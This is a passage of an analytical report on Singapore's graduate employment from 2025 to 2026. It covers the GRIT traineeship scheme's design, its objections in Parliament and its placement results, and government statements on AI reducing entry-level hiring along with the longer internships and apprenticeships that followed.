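There appears to be no representative poll on the speech or on GRIT. The closest substitute is a straw poll of 105 recent graduates in CNA's *Long hunts, few replies* (2025), conducted from 7 to 10 August, a week before Wong spoke. Just over a quarter had no full-time job, and 60% of all respondents had found the search difficult. Asked what would make them more confident, 55.2% chose paid internships or traineeships, almost the same share as chose a better understanding of what employers wanted. This suggests some demand for the traineeships Wong was about to announce, but the 105 volunteers are not a representative sample of graduates.

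About two-thirds of them named intense competition from other applicants as a challenge. One, Marissa Koh, applied for nearly 100 jobs before an advertising agency hired her in July. She had wondered whether she was not good enough or there were too few jobs.

The evidence of what people think of GRIT itself is only anecdotal. Batam News Asia, drawing on reports in the Singapore press, describes a 24-year-old computer science graduate, "Ms N", who searched for half a year and sent more than 150 applications before she became a developer. She thought the allowance would help but feared that trainees would end up "stuck in a cycle of temporary stints". Another jobseeker, aged 27, called the scheme a decent starting point and wanted to know more about the hosts.

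Online comments split along similar lines. Stomp's *'Welcome to $2.4k starting pay'* (2025) collected some from a Reddit discussion, where one person asked why a company would pay a graduate $4,000 or more when it could have one for $2,500. Another said all of their friends who had done the earlier traineeships had been kept on with good pay. REACH, the government's feedback unit, held a day-long Telegram chat on 25 August. In *REACH (Telegram) 91*, a copy of the chat kept by the blogger babe118 (2025), one contributor wondered whether companies would hire trainees and then advertise fewer ordinary graduate jobs. These comments do not measure public opinion, because commenters are self-selected, but they do show that politicians were not the only people worried about cheap labour.

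Two larger surveys covered related subjects. The CFA Institute's *Singapore Graduates Embrace AI Skills, but Share Concerns Over Automation* (2025) reports on a polling company's online survey of 300 students and recent graduates in Singapore in March and April. Of these, 47% expected AI and automation to make the job they wanted harder to get, compared with 67% across all the countries surveyed. Yet 88% were confident about their careers. YouGov's *Singaporeans are more confident about career growth at home* (2025) found in September that 40% of 746 adults felt secure in their jobs. The figure was 50% for Generation Z, the youngest group, but the question was about current jobs, so it did not cover graduates without one. Those who felt insecure most often blamed economic uncertainty.

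### Tan's figures for the 2025 cohort

On 23 September, Tan gave a joint answer to twenty questions from Members of Parliament on graduate jobs and GRIT. Two PAP members, Yip Hon Weng and Xie Yao Quan, had asked why fewer new graduates were finding permanent work. Tan replied that this was not happening so far in the 2025 cohort.

| Position in June of the graduation year | 2024 cohort | 2025 cohort |
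|---|---|---|
| In work | 8,600 (48%) | 9,300 (52%) |
| In permanent work | 37% | 44% |

The figures are in the Ministry of Manpower's text of Tan's answer. Many people only begin looking for work in June, and Tan expected the 2025 figures to rise as the 2024 cohort's had, to 88% a year later. But Yip and Xie had asked about the fall between the 2023 and 2024 cohorts in the universities' survey. Tan acknowledged that fall but did not explain it.

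He then explained why graduates might feel worse off even though more of them had jobs. About 2,400 more graduates than the year before had started looking for work straight away instead of studying further or taking a break. Only about 700 more had found jobs, so an extra 1,700 were still searching.

Tan's 52% and 48% are shares of all graduates, about 17,900 each year, including those who did not yet want a job. Among those who did want one, the share who had found one must have fallen. The number of jobseekers, counting those already hired, grew by 2,400, but the number with jobs grew by only 700. That is 29% of the increase, whereas at least 48% of the previous year's jobseekers had work by June. Since the 2025 jobseekers cannot have outnumbered the whole cohort, the share must have fallen by roughly three percentage points or more. This need not mean that employers were hiring less,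 because people who had only just begun looking would also lower the rate. But graduates who felt the search was harder than the year before may well have been right.

Tan also named outside causes of graduates' anxiety: trade tensions, tariffs, geopolitical conflict and "growing concerns over artificial intelligence taking over entry-level jobs".

He said the scheme was meant to offer a limited number of good traineeships "to provide reassurance to graduates". He warned that GRIT's results might differ from those of the Covid-era programme, which was meant to reduce unemployment in a crisis. GRIT's limited aim helps explain why it had 800 places, fewer than half the number of extra jobseekers. That aim is also more modest than the one most people would have taken from the speech.

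### The objections to GRIT

| Objection | Who raised it | Tan's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Low pay | Louis Chua (Workers' Party) | The top allowance was about half the median starting pay of university graduates, so that trainees would still prefer a full-time job |
| No employee status | Chua | GRIT was for training. Employment subsidies were for people with lasting barriers to work, such as those with disabilities |
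| Fewer full-time jobs for graduates | Gerald Giam (Workers' Party) and Poh Li San (PAP), who asked about the number of places | The scheme was small beside 30,000 entry-level vacancies, and its low pay and short length would limit the harm |
| Displacement of existing workers | Kenneth Tiong (Workers' Party) and Ng Shi Xuan (PAP) | The agency would check that hosts had not recently cut similar jobs, and the allowance was lower than for mid-career trainees |
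| No permanent job at the end | Eileen Chong (Workers' Party), Patrick Tay and Lee Hui Ying (both PAP) | The agency would "strongly encourage" hosts to hire, and would continue the subsidy for those that did so after at least three months |

The reply on pay is reasonable for a university graduate with other offers, since low pay gives that person a reason to keep looking. But the low pay meant to stop graduates from settling for a traineeship also makes trainees cheaper for the host, which could encourage a company to offer traineeships in place of jobs. Tan relied on the small number of places to limit this risk. Chua had asked how the allowance compared with the pay of university, polytechnic and ITE graduates, but Tan gave only the university comparison.

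Tan had a principle on employee status but left a practical problem unsolved. Ng had also asked about excessive hours, rest and sick leave, and what trainees could do if a host mistreated them. Tan said Workforce Singapore would review each host's training plan and check in with trainees, which might bring abuses to light. He did not promise sick leave or set a limit on hours in his answer.

The check on recent job cuts guarded against companies dismissing staff and filling their places with trainees, but it would not catch a company that stopped advertising junior posts. Tiong had asked for audits that would cover employers who replaced one trainee with another, and for a public list of companies barred for misusing the grants. Tan offered selection and checks but did not take up the idea of a list.

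The subsidy for hosts that hired trainees early resembled what Faizal had proposed in August. It gave companies some reason to decide before the six months ended, but hiring remained voluntary. Yip had asked what the scheme's targets were, and Chong had asked how the ministry would measure the quality of placements and ensure that a high proportion of trainees moved into full-time jobs. Tan did not give a target for permanent jobs or say what conversion rate would be low enough for him to consider GRIT a failure.

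## Results of the measures and Wong's later statements, October 2025 to December 2026

GRIT opened for applications in October 2025, and its first trainees started in December. By 6 February 2026 it had placed nearly 350 people at more than 50 companies and 60 public agencies, according to Workforce Singapore's *Update on GRaduate Industry Traineeships (GRIT) and GRIT@Gov Programmes* (2026). Gerald Giam of the Workers' Party asked in Parliament whether this was in line with the government's projections and when hosts would fill all 800 places. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on GRIT outcomes* (2026) contains neither a projection nor a date.

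The Ministry of Manpower updated the count in two later parliamentary answers, *Written Answer to PQ on Fresh Graduate Employment* (2026) in August and *Written Answer to PQ on GRIT* (2026) in September.

| Date in 2026 | Trainees placed so far | Applications compared with the October 2025 launch |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Close to 350 | Not given |
| Around the end of February | Close to 400 | Down about 90% |
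| End of June | More than 550 | Not given |
| July | Close to 600 | Down 85% |

The first 350 trainees were split roughly equally between companies and public agencies. By February, agencies had filled nearly 60% of their 300 planned places, and companies only about 35% of their 500. Small and medium enterprises had taken about a third of the trainees in companies, and had offered about a third of the vacancies. Large firms got most of the benefit, as Faizal Yahya had predicted, but the smaller firms that took part seem to have filled their places just as easily.

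### Why places stayed empty

The ministry explained that many hosts had told it people were turning down traineeships because they had full-time jobs or other opportunities. This is plausible, and it is what Tan See Leng had wanted when he defended the low allowance. But the information came from hosts, and the ministry did not say how many of those who declined had a job. The fall in applications is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two years' worth of graduates could apply as soon as the scheme opened, so applications were bound to drop after the first rush.

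Low pay and embarrassment could also have kept people away. A June 2026 Bloomberg report, which the South China Morning Post published as *‘Ashamed’: Singapore graduates settle for half pay in brutal jobs market* (2026), put the lowest allowance at around two-thirds of the wage of a McDonald's management trainee, a job that does not require a degree. Lee Jia En, a 25-year-old graduate on the scheme, recalled thinking that four years of study had led to a job paying half of what friends earned. Lee decided to "eat humble pie" and accepted, hoping it would lead to the next job.

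One trainee's acceptance does not show how many others declined. The two explanations could also both be true, since a graduate who finds the allowance humiliating has more reason to keep looking for work, and the ministry may then describe them as someone who found a job. To distinguish between the explanations, the ministry would have to ask the people who declined and those who never applied for their reasons.

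In August Liang Eng Hwa, a PAP member of Parliament, asked whether GRIT needed to be expanded significantly. The ministry had opened it to 2026 graduates and said it was prepared to improve it further if necessary. Up to 250 of the 800 places were still empty at the end of June, so extra places alone would have made little difference.

### The first 280 trainees to finish

By the end of July, 280 trainees had completed their traineeships. About half had jobs, according to the ministry's September answer, and about four in ten of those were with their hosts. So about 20% of everyone who had finished stayed with their host.

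Fadli Fawzi, a Workers' Party member of Parliament, asked why the 20% was so low. The ministry replied that the figures were early, because many trainees had finished only recently, and that it expected the figures to improve. His colleague Andre Low asked how many trainees had entered full-time permanent work, but the ministry had no data separating permanent jobs from other kinds. This gap is serious because the scheme was meant to help graduates into permanent jobs, and members of Parliament had raised the question before it opened.

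Press figures differ from the ministry's. CNA's *Graduate industry traineeships* (2026), of 21 August, put the number who had finished at "more than 140", half the ministry's total of 280. CNA may have used an earlier count or left out part of the scheme. In November, *刘洁敏：人力部考虑推动周期更长“学徒制”培训 以及加强再就业帮助* (2026), a report in Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language daily, gave about 250 finishers, 60% of them in work. The number who have finished cannot fall, so the November figure must cover a narrower group or be wrong. Sixty per cent of 250 is 150 people, only about ten more than in July, so the rise from 50% to 60% is not good evidence of improvement.

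As with the SGUnited Traineeships, there is no comparison group, so none of these figures shows what GRIT achieved. Tushara (2026) reports in *More S’pore university, polytechnic graduates land jobs by the one-year mark* that seven in ten university graduates who were unemployed six months after leaving had found work by the one-year mark. This doesn't prove that GRIT's trainees would have done better without it, because the two groups differed. GRIT's trainees also came from polytechnics, ITE and private colleges, the ministry described them as graduates who needed more help, and some had been looking for work for only a few weeks since finishing their studies.

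Over 95% of trainees found their tasks relevant and 98% reported enough supervision, which is some evidence against the mistreatment critics had feared. More than eight in ten hosts said they were likely to take part again, but this is harder to interpret because a company using trainees as cheap labour would also want more of them.

The ministry's three answers give no results for the 2025 rally's other measures: the career fairs, the CDC job matching and the changes to the Level-Up Programme.

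### Graduate jobs in 2026, and AI's part

Of about 18,000 recent graduates of the autonomous universities, 9,100 had jobs in June 2026, slightly fewer than the 9,300 a year earlier. Another 3,600 were still looking, so about 28% of those who wanted work did not have it yet. The other 5,400 were neither working nor looking for work, mostly because they were studying further or taking a break.

The ministry compared the 3,600 jobseekers with 32,800 entry-level vacancies for professionals, managers, executives and technicians (PMETs) in March, up from 32,500 in December. That is about nine vacancies per jobseeker, but polytechnic and private-college graduates, earlier cohorts and people changing careers can compete for the same posts. The total also does not show how many vacancies suit a given graduate or how many employers would accept someone without experience. The figures are still evidence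 against a sudden collapse in entry-level jobs.

By the autumn, officials sounded more cautious. Jasmin Lau, who became the ministry's Acting Minister after a July reshuffle, told Parliament that graduates were taking longer to find jobs, according to CNA's *Fresh grads taking longer to secure jobs* (2026). Retrenched workers were also finding it harder to return to work, and the decline was among the sharpest for people under 30 and those with tertiary education.

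In November Lau told Lianhe Zaobao that about 18 in 20 new graduates received a job offer within six months, compared with about 19 in 20 before. Lau called the situation sound, but the share without an offer had roughly doubled, from about one in 20 to about two in 20. This comparison is imprecise because the figures are rounded.

In the same round of interviews, Lau gave the clearest official account of how much of this was due to AI (Ng, 2026, *MOM plans to increase worker support ahead of job market shifts*, The Straits Times). Retrenchments had reached a preliminary 4,800 in the third quarter, the most since the pandemic, and nine in ten of the people affected were PMETs. Lau attributed most of the restructuring behind the retrenchments to global events such as changing tariffs and conflict in the Middle East, and said AI had not yet reached the stage of displacing workers. It had, however,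 affected firms' willingness to hire, with some hiring more slowly while they tried it out.

The remark about hiring matters more to graduates than the one about displacement, because a company can shut beginners out by leaving junior posts empty, which doesn't show up in retrenchment figures. Lau also saw signs of "job hugging", where people stay in their current jobs, leaving fewer openings for newcomers whether or not AI is involved.

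In *Fixing the ‘bottom rung’* (Koh, 2026), business and recruitment groups said they still wanted graduates but now expected them to check and correct AI's output. Linda Teo of the recruitment firm ManpowerGroup gave the example of junior finance staff, who used to consolidate spreadsheets and look for inconsistencies. AI can now help with that, but someone has to verify the results and investigate discrepancies. Graduates with industry experience would have an advantage. This is an obstacle for beginners, because people used to learn to spot wrong figures by doing the work that AI is taking over.

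The evidence was stronger in 2026 than in 2025, when ministers had spoken only of graduates' anxieties. The manpower minister now accepted that AI was slowing some hiring. But the evidence consisted of accounts from a minister and employers, and included no estimate of how many graduate jobs AI had removed or delayed.

### From "every worker" to the "bottom rung"

Wong's language also changed during 2026. At the May Day Rally he said that the government might not be able to protect every job, "But we will protect every worker." He had said much the same about jobs in his 2025 Budget speech, but the promise to protect every worker went further than his assurance at the 2025 National Day Rally about keeping Singaporeans at the centre. It is also easier to tell whether the new promise has been broken, since a worker who loses a job and gets no help would have a clear complaint.

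Parliament debated the promise within days, on a motion from NTUC's Ng Chee Meng that Singapore must not have jobless growth as it adopts AI. The Workers' Party supported the motion but doubted that existing policies could prevent jobless growth. In *Speech by Andre Low On An Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transition*, Low (2026) made three criticisms.

Low first criticised SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support, which pays people who lose their jobs up to $6,000 over six months, starting at $1,500 a month and falling to $750. Only people who had earned $5,000 a month or less qualify. Low argued that shrinking payments push people to take the first job they can get. In the ministry's figures for the last quarter of 2025, 43.6% of retrenched PMETs had not found work within six months. The Workers' Party preferred insurance that would pay 40% of a person's last salary for six months, with no income limit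 for claimants. According to a note to the speech, payments would be capped at 40% of the median income, so a well-paid professional would qualify but receive a much smaller share of their old salary.

Low's second complaint was that tax breaks for AI and training treat a firm that retrains its staff the same as one that replaces them. He proposed a tax credit for firms that retrain workers for jobs using AI instead of dismissing them, though it would be hard to prove that a firm had intended to dismiss a worker. Finally, he wanted an annual audit of whether wages were rising with productivity in the four industries where the government was investing most in AI. The audit is the best of the three ideas, because it would let Parliament check Wong's promise.

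Tan See Leng, then Minister for Manpower, told the House that the government could not protect every job but would "do our best to support and protect every worker". This was slightly weaker than Wong's version and did not answer Low's points. Parliament passed the motion unanimously on 6 May. The government later moved some way towards its critics on Low's first point. By November it was considering payments to more retrenched workers, for longer periods, according to CNA's *More support for retrenched workers, longer training stints for fresh grads* (2026).

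Low's proposals would have done little for people looking for a first job, and a tax credit for keeping existing staff might make firms less willing to hire beginners. In a Straits Times commentary on 11 May, Li Jia, an economist at Singapore Management University, approved of the May Day approach but thought the speech had paid less attention to graduates. Like Laurel Teo in 2025, Li feared that if firms used AI instead of hiring beginners, the country would run short of experienced people. Li suggested a temporary hiring credit, more structured traineeships or salary support for first jobs.

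Wong's National Day message in August 2026 mentioned young people only briefly. He promised to use AI to "create better jobs" and to invest in training for every worker, according to *Singapore's PM promises AI will lift workers, not leave them behind* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also said Singapore would help the young gain industry experience and move into emerging sectors.

In his *National Day Rally 2026* speech on 23 August (Wong, 2026), Wong said AI had moved even faster than many expected and now included agents that carry out tasks for people. He praised a family events business that used agents for marketing and operations. His main example of threatened jobs was driving. Self-driving vehicles were being tested in Punggol, a residential district, and Wong promised taxi and private-hire drivers that the government would not let adoption "run ahead of our ability to retrain and support affected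 drivers". The passage on technology did not mention graduates.

The promise to drivers included a test of how fast is too fast, which the 2025 speech lacked. The promise is also unusually easy to keep because the government decides which vehicles may use the roads, whereas it has no comparable control over an accounting firm that buys software and hires two juniors instead of five.

Wong finally connected AI with young people's first jobs on 12 October, in a public conversation with Tan Su Shan, the chief executive of DBS, Singapore's largest bank. He worried that a "bottom rung of the career ladder that is broken" might leave young people without enough training, according to AsiaOne's *Reskilling and upskilling workers amid AI adoption* (2026). He expected AI to replace new employees' routine work, but warned firms "not to automate away the learning that comes from it", as quoted in CNA's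 *Singapore government worried AI may break 'bottom rung' of career ladder* (2026).

This went well beyond the 2025 rally, where he had discussed graduates' job worries without mentioning AI. It was still a warning about what might happen, and his remedy was mostly an appeal to employers to pay attention to training and mentoring, which he said the government was working on with them and with unions. But a firm saves money now by automating junior work, while the benefit of training a beginner comes years later and may go to a competitor who hires that person away. Tharman Shanmugaratnam, Singapore's President, went further the same day at a panel with the heads of the IMF and the World Bank. He argued that governments must give private companies incentives to hire graduates, according to *Govts must incentivise private sector to hire fresh grads* (Tham, 2026).

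Tan Su Shan asked Wong whether Singapore had chosen the harder road by adopting AI more slowly. He said it had, and that the alternative was mass unemployment worldwide and a strong backlash against technology. *S’pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI* (Devaraj, 2026) reports that he described a rollout over "a decade or so", which would leave time to retrain people and match them to new jobs. He accepted that some retrenchments would happen, but asked companies to warn workers in advance so that unions could help them. A decade is hard to reconcile with his remark in August about how fast AI was moving. Singapore can slow some uses of AI at home, but its banks and technology companies compete with foreign firms that may adopt it faster.

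### Longer internships and apprenticeships

Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, had already announced almost 2,000 technology job and training openings on 20 August, put together with more than 20 partners, according to Xinhua's *Singapore curates 2,000 AI job, training opportunities* (2026). The openings were for both graduates and mid-career workers, so the total does not show how many were first jobs.

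A week after Wong's warning, the government announced about 3,000 year-long internships over three years, which it said were a response to AI. Tan Kiat How, a Senior Minister of State, said junior engineers used to learn by writing simple programs and fixing errors, tasks that AI could now help with. Employers still needed experienced engineers, he said, but "those engineers need to begin somewhere" (Koh, 2026, *Year-long internships to be offered to 3,000 tertiary students*). Students would earn course credit, and firms could receive up to $1,000 a month for each intern. If firms received the maximum for every intern for twelve months, the subsidy would total about $36 million.

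The programme partly expanded internships that polytechnic and ITE students had been able to take since 2022, opening them to university students. According to CNA's *3,000 year-long internships to be offered to tertiary students* (2026), they are only for students of information and digital technologies, though the employers can be in other industries, such as finance and healthcare. A thousand places a year could make a considerable difference in that field but very little outside it. Because the internships take place before graduation, they don't help graduates who are still looking for work.

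A year of experience should help students meet employers' new demands, but employers do not have to hire them afterwards. Natasha Choy of NTUC Youth warned that longer internships without meaningful learning could "risk replacing entry-level roles". Critics had raised much the same worry about GRIT. Vanessa Tang preferred apprenticeships in The Straits Times' *Apprenticeships, not internships, will boost fresh grad employment* (2026), arguing that companies will still need experienced professionals in five or ten years.

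Lau similarly told Lianhe Zaobao in November that the main lesson from GRIT was that three months was too short. Lau said graduates could not learn the skills companies needed in that time, and companies had little reason to invest in them. The ministry was therefore considering longer apprenticeships. Ryan Peh, the ITE student, had already asked for more than short-term placements in August 2025, before the scheme opened.

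The new programme could give structured training to at least 1,000 people from the 2027 cohort, with wage and training support for their employers, according to Zaidi (2026), in *Acting Manpower Minister Jasmin Lau on supporting fresh graduates and retrenched workers*. It was still under consideration on 19 November. If wage support meant that participants would be employees, it would also address one of the main objections to GRIT. Pay may matter more than the number of places, since about a quarter of GRIT's places were still empty in July.
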